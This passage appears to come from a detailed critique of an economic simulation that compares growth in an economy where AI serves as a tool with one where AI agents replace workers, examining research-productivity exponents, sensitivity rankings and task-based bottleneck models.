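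By this measure, US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has stayed flat or declined. A given amount of research therefore produces less than a twentieth of the growth it once did. Computer chips show a similar pattern. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

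To convert such figures into φ, divide the idea production function by A and by the number of researchers. With β at 1, this gives

research productivity = λ / A^(1−φ)

The exponent 1−φ is the percentage by which research productivity falls when technology rises by 1 percent. Chip density doubled about 20 times in 40 years while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or about 16 percent per doubling. That makes 1−φ about 0.2 and φ about 0.8. For productivity in the semiconductor industry, 1−φ is 0.4, and for the whole economy it is 3.1. Almeida and colleagues used these exponents in their two-field model.

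| Measure of technology | φ | Researchers needed to keep the same growth rate after technology doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.8 | 1.2 times as many |
| Semiconductor productivity | 0.6 | 1.3 times as many |
| Technology in Sytsma's model | 0.45 | 1.5 times as many |
| US total factor productivity | −2.1 | 8.6 times as many |

Chip research also became harder, even though its φ is high. The number of researchers needed for Moore's law grew by more than 7 percent a year, compared with about 4 percent for the whole economy. But chip density grew by about 40 percent a year, so each doubling added little difficulty. The value of φ depends on what one counts as technology, and an estimate for one industry can't simply be applied to the whole economy.

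### The source and sign of Sytsma's value

Sytsma attributes the 0.45 to direct estimates by Bloom and colleagues, and writes that they find a φ of around 0.5 in various industries. The economy-wide estimate is much lower, at −2.1, and is the relevant one because Sytsma also measures technology by economy-wide total factor productivity. The closest match is the estimate for semiconductors, where 1−φ is 0.4 and φ is 0.6. A mix-up between φ and 1−φ would also explain why the report reverses the meaning of the sign, but Sytsma doesn't say which estimate the 0.45 comes from.

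A φ of −2.1 matches historical growth much better than a φ of 0.45. If technology growth started at 1.5 percent a year in the 1930s and research effort then rose 23-fold at a steady pace over 80 years, growth would have climbed to about 6 percent a year with φ at 0.45, but drifted down to 1.3 percent with φ at −2.1.

The simulations seem to use 0.45 with a positive sign, as in the printed equation. Sytsma reports that technology growth without AI averages 1.1 percent over the 20 years. If growth starts at 0.9 percent and the number of researchers grows by 2.4 percent a year, the equation gives an average of 1.1 percent with an exponent of 0.45 and 1.0 percent with an exponent of −0.45. Growth that starts at 0.9 percent and averages 1.1 percent must have risen, although Sytsma says that it slows moderately over the period.

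The sign also matters for Δφ, a parameter that changes φ as agents take over a larger share of research. Sytsma describes positive values as extra bottlenecks, such as agents crowding each other out, and negative values as better organisation. In the printed equation, however, a positive Δφ speeds up discovery. Because Δφ ranges symmetrically from −0.03 to 0.03, swapping the labels leaves the average growth gap unchanged, but anyone using the model to study crowding would get the effect backwards.

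The size of the effect is also odd. According to Sytsma, a change of 0.01 in Δφ moves the growth gap by nearly 1 percentage point near the middle of the range and by up to 3 points towards the ends. Across the whole range, the gap moves by at least 6 points, which is more than its average of 3.8. Yet Δφ is not among the three parameters that Sytsma finds most important for predicting the gap.

If technology (A) is an index that starts at 1, raising φ by 0.01 has no immediate effect, and it speeds up discovery by only 1.4 percent once technology has quadrupled. But if output is measured in dollars and labour in workers, A for the United States starts at roughly 100,000, and the same change immediately speeds up discovery by 12 percent. Sytsma doesn't state the units, so some of this sensitivity may come from the choice of units rather than from how research works.

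### What φ does to each world

If the number of researchers keeps growing by 2.4 percent a year, technology growth eventually reaches 2.4/(1 − φ) percent a year. With φ at 0.45, growth rises from 0.9 percent at the start of the model to 4.4 percent in the long run, even without any AI, but in 2045 it is still only 1.3 percent. With φ at −2.1, long-run growth is 0.8 percent, close to the starting rate.

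The next table compares the two values over 20 years. ψ is 0.5 in the case with tools, and research effort is throughout 11 times what it would be without AI in the case with agents. Each case starts from the same 0.9 percent before AI arrives.

| Average technology growth per year, 2025–2045 | φ = 0.45 | φ = −2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Tools | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Agents | 8.0% | 3.5% |
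| Agents minus tools | 6.4 points | 2.3 points |

The lower φ reduces growth by 0.4 percentage points with tools and by 4.5 percentage points with agents. Growth falls more with agents because they push technology further and so reach the harder ideas sooner. By 2045, technology in the agent case is growing by 6.7 percent a year with φ at 0.45, but by 1.8 percent with φ at −2.1.

These figures cover only research. Agents also add to output by producing goods, and for a given level of technology that gain doesn't depend on φ. With the economy-wide estimate, the growth gap would therefore shrink by a smaller proportion than in the table, and a larger share of the remaining gap would come from agents working in production. The gap would shrink most in an economy that used agents only as researchers.

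### The falling ability of the average researcher

In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue that part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from a fall in the average ability of researchers. The number of researchers in the United States rose sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. If the most able people were already in research, the newcomers would have lowered the average, and research productivity would have fallen even if ideas had been no harder to find.

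Ekerdt and Wu infer researchers' ability from their earnings because they can't observe it directly. People who left research had been earning about 8 percent less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin of leaving are less able than average. Earnings among graduates also became more unequal as more people went to university, as would be expected if the new graduates were less able than earlier ones. Ekerdt and Wu fit a model to these patterns and estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49 percent, nearly all of it because university education expanded. A revised version of the paper, with data up to 2021, also finds that average ability halved.

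The correction to φ is simple. The number of researchers grew by about 2.6 percent a year and ability fell by about 1.2 percent a year, so effective research effort grew by only 1.4 percent. If technology grew by 1.5 percent a year, φ is

1 − 1.4/1.5 = 0.07

Without the correction, it would be −0.72. In the example with tools and agents, this change raises the difference in technology growth from 3.5 to 5.0 points.

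The corrected value of φ is also just above zero, the threshold for explosive growth when agents only do research and β is 1. But the estimate is too imprecise to establish that φ is above the threshold, since φ would be −0.08 if technology had grown by 1.3 percent a year instead of 1.5.

The weakest step is the assumption that selection explains the entire rise in earnings inequality among graduates. If pay at the top rose for other reasons, ability fell by less and φ is lower. But other data also suggest that ability fell. In an appendix updated in July 2026, Ekerdt and Wu report that people who became scientists and engineers had lower test scores in a group first surveyed in 1997 than in one first surveyed in 1979, while other workers' scores did not fall. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also had about 40 percent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s,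 after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors. However, the patent data can't rule out that newer inventors are less productive because they have more to learn rather than because they are less able.

Other estimates vary even more widely. Ekerdt and Wu list values from −19 to 0.88, the highest of which comes from a study of the people expelled to Germany after the Second World War. Sytsma's 0.45 is within this range but well above even the corrected estimate for the United States.

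Without this correction, the past record of human research understates what more agents would add. A country that doubles its number of human researchers may have to hire less able people, but a company can double its number of agents without lowering their average ability, because it runs more copies of the same model.

It may also overstate what more people would add. Between 1960 and 2017, researchers' ability fell as the research share of the labour force grew. If ability kept falling in the same proportion to that growth, effective human research effort in Sytsma's model would grow by about 1 percent a year instead of 2.4 percent. Accounting for ability would then lower growth in Tool World and raise the returns to adding agents, both of which would widen the growth gap.

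### Whether AI would change φ

All these estimates describe research by people, and some of the reasons ideas get harder to find are specific to people. In a 2009 paper, Benjamin Jones called one of these reasons the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can add anything new. Jones found that, over time, inventors were getting older before making their first invention, becoming more specialised, and working more often in teams.

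If a researcher has 30 productive years and each doubling of technology adds two years of training, each doubling lowers their lifetime output by about 7 percent, which is equivalent to lowering φ by 0.1. An agent avoids most of this loss because its developer trains a model once and every copy starts with the same knowledge. A single model can also know many fields, so it may need less coordination between specialists. In this example, if agents removed the loss entirely, φ would rise by 0.1, more than three times the largest change that Sytsma allows.

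Training a model on a growing stock of knowledge also costs money, but the developer can spread that cost over millions of copies. The part of φ that would remain matters more. If researchers have already found the easy ideas, the rest are harder for an agent too. Sytsma points out that even superintelligent researchers might face more complex problems, slow experiments and more difficulty coordinating as their teams grow. For example, designing a drug with AI would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

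Better access to existing knowledge could offset some of this. In the model by Agrawal and colleagues, tools that help people search the literature raise φ, and Sytsma suggests that AI might be especially good at combining findings from specialised fields. This benefit doesn't require agents. If AI raised φ equally in both worlds, agents would still gain more, because they do more research and φ matters more as ideas accumulate. But Sytsma's model lets φ change only in Agent World, so the advantage it gives agents includes an improvement that tools might also bring.

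Agents could also duplicate each other's work, because copies of one model have the same training and may try the same ideas in the same order. Sytsma includes this duplication in Δφ, but it belongs in β, the exponent that allows for duplication among researchers working at the same time.

If β were 0.5 instead of 1, making research effort 11 times as high would raise technology growth from 0.9 percent to 3.0 percent rather than 9.9 percent. Lowering φ by 0.03 has a much smaller effect, slowing discovery by only 4 percent once technology has quadrupled from a starting level of 1. Sytsma's simulations fix β at 1, so they leave out most of the slowdown that duplication could cause.

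β and φ are hard to estimate separately from historical data, because when growth is steady we can infer only the ratio β/(1−φ) in the long-run growth formula. The economy-wide estimate of this ratio is about 0.32, which is consistent with β = 1 and φ = −2.1, but also with β = 0.5 and φ = −0.55. Both pairs give the same long-run growth for a steadily growing research workforce, but very different results when a large number of agents arrives at once.

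There is little reason to assume β is the same for agents as for people. Rival laboratories often work on the same problem without telling each other, while one company could assign each of its agents a different approach and share every result among them immediately. That would reduce duplication as long as there were enough promising approaches for all the agents. If the agents all judged the same few approaches to be promising, adding more agents would mostly produce the same discoveries slightly sooner.

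## Simulating an economy with tools and an economy with agents

Sytsma's simulation runs the equations for production, hardware and research together, one year at a time from 2025 to 2045, and starts both worlds from the same point. Because many parameters are uncertain, Sytsma repeats the comparison 1,000 times. Nine parameters take a new value in each run: the saving rate, the boost that tools give researchers (ψ), the share of output spent on hardware (s_c), the conversion rate (χ), the productivity of agents in production (ω) and in research (ψ_agent), the takeoff year, η and Δφ.

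Sytsma uses Latin hypercube sampling because purely random draws can cluster in one part of a range and miss another. The method divides each parameter's range into as many slices as there are runs, takes one value from each slice, and combines the values of different parameters at random.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean output in 2045, relative to no AI | Mean output in 2045, relative to Tool World |
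|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 | |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 | 3.55 |

The growth rate without AI matches the Congressional Budget Office's projection for the United States. Tool World's gain is harder to reproduce. With ψ at 0.5, the middle of its range, the printed equations make technology about 10 percent higher by 2045. That should raise output by at least 6 percent, but Sytsma reports an average of 3 percent. The difference would change the growth gap by less than 0.2 percentage points, but it suggests that the simulation departs from the printed equations.

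### The average run and the typical run

The growth gap has a mean of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. A few runs with enormous growth raise the mean, and they affect the comparison of output in 2045 even more.

After 20 years, an economy growing by 4.6 percent a year, the median for Agent World, is about 1.65 times as large as one growing by 2.0 percent. At the mean rate of 5.8 percent, it is 2.1 times as large. Both ratios are well below the reported 3.55, which is the average of the output ratios in all the runs. Sytsma writes in the abstract that the 3.8-point difference "compounds" to an economy nearly four times larger, but a steady gap of that size would make it only about twice as large.

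Because growth compounds, the fastest-growing economies have far more weight in average output than in average growth. Suppose one economy grows 2 percentage points faster than Tool World and another grows 20 points faster. After 20 years, the first is 1.5 times as large as Tool World and the second is 36 times as large, for an average of 19 times. An economy that grew 11 points faster, the average of the two gaps, would be less than 8 times as large.

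Sytsma reports that in some runs Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World. A single run in which it is 1,000 times as large adds 1 to the average ratio across 1,000 runs, so two such runs would be enough to raise the average from 1.65 to 3.55. Agent World would have to grow by about 44 percent a year for 20 years to get that large. Sytsma urges caution about such figures because growth that fast would probably set off changes that the model leaves out. The headline ratio therefore depends heavily on the runs in which the model is least reliable, and the median better describes a typical run.

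The 20-year averages also don't show when the growth happens. In most runs, Agent World takes 10 to 15 years to pull away from Tool World. If a typical Agent World grew at the same rate as Tool World for the first ten years, it would have to grow by about 7.2 percent a year over the next ten to end up 1.65 times as large as Tool World. A simulation that stopped in 2035 would show a much smaller gap.

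### How the ranges shape the results

Even the median is not a forecast, because it depends on the ranges Sytsma chose, in several cases without direct evidence, and on how the draws are spread over each range.

The choice of distribution makes a large difference for χ, which ranges from 0.00001 to 0.01. If every value is equally likely, 90 percent of the runs have a χ above 0.001, and the median is 0.005. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, only a third of the runs do, and the median is about 0.0003. Both are reasonable ways to represent ignorance, but the second gives a typical economy about a sixteenth as many agents for the same hardware, and so a smaller growth gap. Sytsma doesn't say which distribution the simulation uses.

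In a later RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) uses the first method to study when a lead in AI becomes permanent in a model of two competing economic blocs. The report shows how much the range chosen for a parameter can influence the results. One parameter, which ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, determines whether a technological lead tends to shrink or, when the value is positive, to reinforce itself. With uniform draws, 62.5 percent of the values are positive before the simulation starts. The two blocs diverge in about 80 percent of runs, and the parameter is positive in 96 percent of the runs where the leader becomes 100 times as rich as its rival. Sytsma acknowledges that the upper end of the range has no historical precedent and does not present the results as forecasts.

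The first simulation also appears to draw each parameter independently, although some of them would probably move together. If agents needed little hardware, buying hardware for them would be more profitable, so a high χ should encourage a high s_c. With independent draws, about 10 runs in 1,000 have both parameters in the top tenth of their ranges, compared with 100 if the two always rose together. Linking them would therefore produce more runs with extreme growth and more with hardly any agents.

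### Which parameters matter most

To find out which parameters drive the growth gap, Sytsma fits a random forest to the results. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the runs. Each tree splits its runs into groups using a series of questions, such as whether χ is above 0.005, and predicts a growth gap for each group. Sytsma then shuffles the values of one parameter among the runs and measures that parameter's importance by how much worse the forest's predictions become.

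χ comes first, and s_c and ψ_agent are also highly predictive. The other parameters matter much less. A second forest, which predicts only whether the growth gap is negative, has the same three at the top. (The text and the note under the chart disagree about which colour of bar belongs to which forest, but this doesn't affect the top three.)

χ and s_c do almost the same thing in the model. Apart from hardware that already existed in 2025, doubling either one doubles the number of agents for a given output and hardware price. But Sytsma lets χ vary 1,000-fold and s_c only 33-fold. If both had the same range, they would be about equally important.

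In production, doubling ω has the same effect on the effective labour force as doubling the number of agents. But ω ranks lower, partly because its range is only tenfold and partly because it has no direct effect on research. The ranking therefore reflects both how strongly a parameter affects growth and how uncertain Sytsma considers it to be.

The ranking is therefore a reasonable guide to what researchers should try to measure, provided the ranges reflect what they know. If they could estimate χ to within a factor of two, the results would vary much less and χ would fall in the ranking, even though the economy would depend on it as much as before.

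The ranking can't include parameters with fixed values. Sytsma keeps the baseline φ at 0.45 in every run, although changing it to the economy-wide estimate of −2.1 reduced the difference in technology growth from 6.4 to 2.3 points in the earlier example. The annual fall in hardware prices, the elasticity of substitution between people and agents, and β are also fixed, and any of these fixed parameters might rank near the top if it were varied.

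Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025), in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, compared seven ways of ranking parameters on three environmental models. They found the choice of ranges especially critical and describe a remedy from earlier work, drawing the ranges themselves at random and repeating the whole analysis. *Functional ANOVA with Multiple Distributions* (2018) sets a strict standard for such a test, under which a parameter is robustly the most important only if its lowest score across all the input distributions considered exceeds the highest score of every other parameter. Sytsma reports no test of this kind.

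The number of runs can also affect the rankings. In two of the three environmental models, with 12 and 13 parameters, Newman and colleagues saw some rankings change when they went from 3,000 runs to 10,000. Sytsma's model has fewer uncertain parameters but only 1,000 runs, and the random forest that predicts a negative gap has only about 20 negative cases. Newman and colleagues also found that two measures of importance from one random forest ranked the top two parameters in opposite orders. But their methods mostly agreed on the overall pattern, so the group of three at the top of Sytsma's ranking is probably more reliable than the order within it.

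The extreme runs may also dominate the ranking, because random forests usually measure accuracy by squared error. A run with a gap of 40 points is about 36 points from the mean, while a run with a gap of 2 points is only about 2 points away, so the first can count 300 times as much as the second. A parameter could rank highly because it explains a few explosive runs, even if it mattered less in ordinary ones.

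A ranking of parameters based on the full set of runs can also be wrong for most smaller regions of the parameter space. *Overcoming global sensitivity limitations* (2025) divided the parameter space of a six-parameter model into 262,144 regions and ranked the parameters in each. The overall ranking was correct in only 1,526 regions, or 0.6 percent. If evidence placed χ near the bottom of its range, for example, Sytsma's ranking might no longer apply.

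### The claimed threshold at 90 percent

Sytsma also argues that agents bring most of their benefit only once they dominate research, so partial adoption may capture only a fraction of it. For each year, Sytsma groups the runs by the share of researchers who are AI agents and averages the growth gap within each group. Growth improves only marginally when the share is below 25 percent, but the gap exceeds 30 points by 2045 when the share is 90 percent or more. An increase from 50 to 90 percent is also associated with a far larger gain than one from 10 to 50 percent.

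The pattern comes from measuring the number of agents as a share. The equations contain no such threshold, because every additional agent adds the same amount to research effort.

| AI share of researchers | AI researchers per human researcher | Research effort relative to people alone, if ψ_agent is 1 | The same, if ψ_agent is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 11 |
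| 90% | 9 | 10 | 91 |
| 99% | 99 | 100 | 991 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1,000 | 9,991 |

Raising the AI share of researchers from 10 to 50 percent adds 0.9 agents per human researcher, and raising it from 50 to 90 percent adds 8. The two steps look the same size on a chart, but the second adds nine times as many agents. Above 90 percent, the number of agents can still rise a hundredfold or more while the share barely changes. The top group therefore includes both economies with nine AI researchers per human and economies with thousands, and its average reflects the fastest-growing of them.

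Nobody in the simulation chooses the AI share either. It is high when agents are cheap and plentiful, and in those runs agents also do most of the work in production. Some of the extra growth in the top group therefore does not come from research. A test of partial adoption would have to hold χ, s_c and the other parameters fixed and limit only the number of agents that do research.

The printed equations give some idea of the result. With a ψ_agent of 10 and an AI share of 25 percent, research effort is 4.3 times as high as with people alone, which would immediately raise technology growth from 0.9 to 3.9 percent. That increase of three percentage points is larger than the median growth gap in the whole simulation, though it would look marginal on a chart that goes up to 30. At a share of 50 percent, research effort is 11 times as high, and in the earlier example with that much research,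 technology grew by an average of 8.0 percent a year over 20 years.

Any permanent limit below 100 percent on AI's share of researchers would lower long-run growth. If AI could never exceed 90 percent of researchers, there could never be more than nine agents for each human researcher, and research effort would eventually grow only as fast as the number of human researchers. Agents would then raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, like tools with a constant ψ. That level could be very high, so the slower growth might not be noticeable for decades.

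Sytsma attributes the threshold to the burden of knowledge. In the group above 90 percent, technology growth falls below its initial rate around 2040 and then recovers to 1.4 times that rate by 2045. Sytsma's explanation is that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the number of agents until there are enough agents to overcome it.

This doesn't fit the equations well. Without the takeoff feature, the number of agents eventually grew by about 20 percent a year in the earlier hardware example. If research effort grows that fast, technology would have to advance by 39 percent a year for rising difficulty to offset that growth. Sytsma reports that technology in this group reaches about four times its initial level by 2045, an average growth rate of only 7.2 percent a year.

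A more likely explanation is that the group's members change. Sytsma sorts the runs again each year, so economies join the top group as their AI share passes 90 percent. The newcomers have fewer agents than existing members, which lowers the average even if growth is rising in every economy. This could also explain how technology quadruples while its growth ends at only 1.4 times the initial rate. The first economies to join the group may already have been growing much faster than the 0.9 percent at which the model starts. Quadrupling would be very hard to explain if the group's initial rate were also 0.9 percent.

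The equations don't specify how agents divide their time, but Sytsma's account of the runs also hints that they split it between research and production as people do. Some runs have less than a tenth as many agents as people, and in some runs AI never makes up more than 10 percent of researchers. These two descriptions match if agents divide their time this way. If every agent did research, a tenth as many agents as workers would already make up more than 90 percent of researchers. This evidence is weak because "less than a tenth" could mean far fewer.

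### The runs in which tools win

In about 2 percent of runs, Tool World has the larger economy in 2045. The difference is small, about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, or 2 percent of output by 2045. Sytsma attributes these cases to agents that are inefficient and short of computing power, and treats them as evidence that agents don't always bring faster growth.

But a shortage of good agents should only make Agent World's advantage small. The gap seems to be negative because the printed research equation for Agent World leaves out the factor 1 + ψ, by which tools multiply human research in Tool World. People therefore lose their tools when agents become available, which contradicts Sytsma's overview of the model, where AI helps human researchers in both worlds.

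Tool World does more research when there are fewer than ψ/ψ_agent AI researchers per human researcher. With a ψ of 0.5 and a ψ_agent of 10, that is fewer than one AI researcher for every 20 human researchers. Tool World then has the larger economy if its lead in technology adds more to output than agents add by working in production.

With the missing term restored, Agent World would have at least as much research effort, labour and investment as Tool World in every run. It could then grow more slowly only because of Δφ, which makes research harder as agents join but has little effect when there are few of them. The omission therefore probably accounts for nearly all of the 2 percent. The size of the shortfall is also consistent with this. With the term missing and no agents, Agent World would grow about 0.2 points more slowly than Tool World on average, and a few agents would make up part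 of that.

Correcting the equation would probably raise the average growth gap by no more than about 0.2 points, since human researchers hardly matter in the runs with many agents. But the economy with agents would then grow faster than the economy with tools almost by definition.

### Built-in advantages and conflicting figures

Sytsma calls Agent World's faster growth unsurprising, because the model ties Tool World's growth to human population growth but not Agent World's. Other assumptions widen the gap. Agents are at least as productive as people from the start and can replace them in any job. Tools never improve and do not directly help with production. Agent World's hardware spending also comes on top of ordinary investment.

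A few assumptions work against agents. Hardware prices fall more slowly than in the Epoch AI study that Sytsma cites, and χ rises far more slowly than recent improvements in AI would suggest. The simulation estimates the gap under a particular set of assumptions, but it can't show whether the assumptions that favour agents outweigh those that work against them.

Sytsma also gives conflicting values for several of the inputs and results:

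| Quantity | Values given |
|---|---|
| Output in 2045, Agent World relative to Tool World | about 3 times, 3.55 times, nearly 4 times |
| Annual depreciation of hardware | 10%, 15% |
| Upper limit of ψ_agent | 10, 20 |
| Growth gap in 2045 with an AI share above 90% | over 15 points, at least 25 points, over 30 points |

The output ratios differ mostly because of loose rounding, and the detailed results support 3.55. The threshold figures differ by a factor of two, which is too much for rounding to explain. They also describe growth in a single year, so they aren't comparable with the 3.8-point average for the whole period.

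Hardware depreciation has a modest effect on the growth gap. If hardware purchases grow by 20 percent a year, the economy eventually has about 17 percent more hardware at a depreciation rate of 10 percent than at 15 percent. Across the runs, Sytsma finds that 1 percent more agents goes with a growth gap about 0.03 points larger, so 17 percent more agents would add roughly half a point.

The upper limit of ψ_agent could matter more. If every value is equally likely, raising the limit from 10 to 20 nearly doubles the average value, from 5.5 to 10.5. In an economy where agents do most of the research, technology would at first grow nearly twice as fast. The higher limit also gives ψ_agent a wider range than ω, which may partly explain why agents' productivity in research ranks above their productivity in ordinary work.

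## Tasks that stay with people and slow growth

Agents in Agent World can do any job, so a shortage of human labour never holds back the economy. Many economists who expect slower growth drop that assumption. In their models, agents do some tasks and people do the rest, and the human tasks become weak links that slow growth.

### Output when AI improves only some tasks

Task models usually combine all the tasks in one formula:

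Y = [average of y^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here y is the output of a single task, the average runs over all tasks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. With σ at 0.5, both exponents are −1, and total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks. A car's average speed works the same way. If it covers half a journey at its usual speed and the other half in no time, its average speed only doubles.

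If AI makes half of all tasks 100 times more productive, output rises to 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or about two, times its original level. The table gives the results for larger shares. Its last column assumes that people initially did all the work and can move freely to the tasks that AI hasn't improved.

| Share of tasks that become 100 times more productive | Output if people stay in their tasks | Output if people move |
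|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 95% | 17 times | 48 times |
| 99% | 50 times | 84 times |
| 100% | 100 times | 100 times |

If people stay in their current tasks, better AI adds almost nothing to output in the first row, because even infinite productivity in half of the tasks only doubles output. Raising the share of tasks that AI improves from 95 to 99 percent triples output. Moving people between tasks also raises output considerably. In the first row, 91 percent of them end up in the half that AI hasn't improved.

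These results depend on σ being below one. Charles Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026) add in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew enormously. If σ were above one, the share should have risen.

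Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Most published estimates for capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from people to machines. But the estimates all come from a time when machines could do only certain kinds of work. Firms with plenty of agents might redesign their products to need less of the work people still do, which would raise σ.

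People may also get better at the tasks they keep. In Jones and Tonetti's model, either a machine or a person does each task, and a better machine never makes a person better at the same task. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people and AI often do a task together. If such help made people 50 percent more productive at the last 5 percent of tasks, output in the table's second row would be 23 times its old level instead of 17. The same help would raise output by less than 2 percent if AI had improved nothing else. Assistive tools for the remaining human tasks therefore become more valuable as agents take over the others.

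### Unlimited software

Suppose AI could do everything that software now does, infinitely well and at no cost. According to Jones and Tonetti, making a group of tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of GDP that the economy spends on those tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so output would rise by 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by 0.9 percent with σ at 0.3.

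They also try a much larger case, in which AI does all the work that a person could do remotely at a computer. They suppose that this work accounts for half of all labour income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, the formula gives a gain of 19 percent (the paper prints 18), which is surprisingly small for an unlimited supply of free cognitive work.

But the formula assumes that nobody changes jobs and that the economy builds no more capital. If half of the workforce moved to the remaining jobs and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48 percent. Once ordinary capital had grown in proportion to output, the gain would be 169 percent. Spread over 20 years, a gain of 19 percent adds 0.9 percentage points a year to growth, and a gain of 169 percent adds 5.1 points. Programmers can't quickly become electricians or nurses, and because they earn more than average, fewer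 than half of all workers would be free to move. The actual gain would probably start near 19 percent and rise over many years.

### How much growth came from past automation

To judge how quickly machines take over tasks, Jones and Tonetti go back to 1950. They split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

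The baseline covers people getting better at tasks and other sources of growth, such as better products. Automating a task adds nothing at first, because a firm switches to a machine when the machine's cost falls to that of a worker. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving while people hardly do.

Official statistics give TFP growth and capital's share of income, but not the share of tasks that machines do. To estimate that share, Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to list tasks that an industry has needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. They then had a chatbot estimate how far firms had automated each task, decade by decade. For private business as a whole, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so they took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

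The technology level that multiplies labour grew by 2.3 percent a year. As machines take over tasks, people concentrate on fewer of them, which with σ at 0.3 contributes 1.7/(1−0.3), or 2.4 percent a year. Subtracting this leaves a baseline of −0.1 percent. Since TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, nearly all of its growth must have come from machines, which improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. This step also assumes that the tasks firms automate next cost at least as much in labour as the average remaining task.

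Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken on a new task. By 2023, the machines' work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have been almost zero, compared with an actual share of 42 percent, and further improvements would have had little effect. TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower.

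The 87 percent figure is sensitive to both σ and the chatbot's answers. With σ at 0.1 it falls to 57 percent, and with σ at 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which would mean that productivity had declined. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the machines' minimum advantage drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the method can no longer show that freezing automation would have slowed growth much. Jones and Tonetti call their use of the chatbot a "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat it many times to find the margin of error. In the prompt they print for the car industry, they ask what fraction of farms have automated each task, wording evidently left over from the agriculture prompt. The conclusion that growth comes from spreading machines to new tasks is plausible, but the 87 percent figure is provisional.

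### Two projections of faster automation

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function in which research uses part of the economy's output. Automation raises output, which funds more research. The new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. They set φ at −2, close to the economy-wide estimate.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines eventually do every task or leave a few to people forever.

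In the second projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent after ten years and approaches 10 percent after twenty. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless people keep some essential tasks. The simulation starts in 2020, but growth was not about to double then. If the acceleration began later, the roughly 40 years until income becomes infinite would also begin later.

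The second projection averages more than 6 percent growth a year over its first 20 years, compared with 5.8 percent in the average run of Agent World. Growth can therefore be very fast despite weak links if machines take over tasks quickly enough.

If some tasks always stay with people, growth eventually falls towards 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Capital's share of income goes to zero, so nearly all income comes from work. In Agent World, labour's share shrinks towards zero instead.

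A single number, Φ, determines whether growth can explode when machines approach full automation without ever quite reaching it. It measures how strongly ideas, automation and investment reinforce each other, and growth explodes if it is above 1. A rough formula in the paper is

Φ ≈ (human improvement + x/(1−σ)) / output growth

where x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With human improvement at 0.5 percent, x at 1.7 percent, σ at 0.3 and output growth at 3 percent, Φ is about 1. The full calibration gives 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry. Changing only σ in the formula would make Φ 0.8 with σ at 0.1 and 1.3 with σ at 0.5, so plausible values of σ fall on both sides of the line. This matters less for the next few decades than it may seem. With Φ at 1.3 and initial growth of 2 percent, the paper's approximation for the time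 to an explosion gives nearly 170 years.

The rate of automation, x, matters more over 20 years, and Coey's best argument against the first projection concerns this rate. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, but firms would direct research at the bottlenecks, because most spending goes there. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5, the half of tasks that AI hasn't improved takes 91 percent of all spending. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, much as Agent World does, and doubts that φ will keep its past value as AI spreads through research.

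Agents might reach the last tasks sooner than earlier machines did, since one model can learn many kinds of work and each earlier machine did only a few. However, Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay with people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Employers already have a strong incentive to automate such work, but that doesn't guarantee success, and adding more digital workers won't help with tasks that none of them can do.

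### Bottlenecks in research

Research also has weak links. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) asks how much faster a field would progress if AI became extremely good at some of its tasks. His main example uses the equivalent of σ = 0.5 and a fixed budget that a laboratory can move between tasks. Machines and other non-labour inputs take a third of research spending. If all of them became infinitely productive, progress would be (3/2)², or 2.25 times as fast. If AI can replace only half of those inputs, because the rest are things like telescopes and buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

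AI can do more by taking over the researchers' own tasks.

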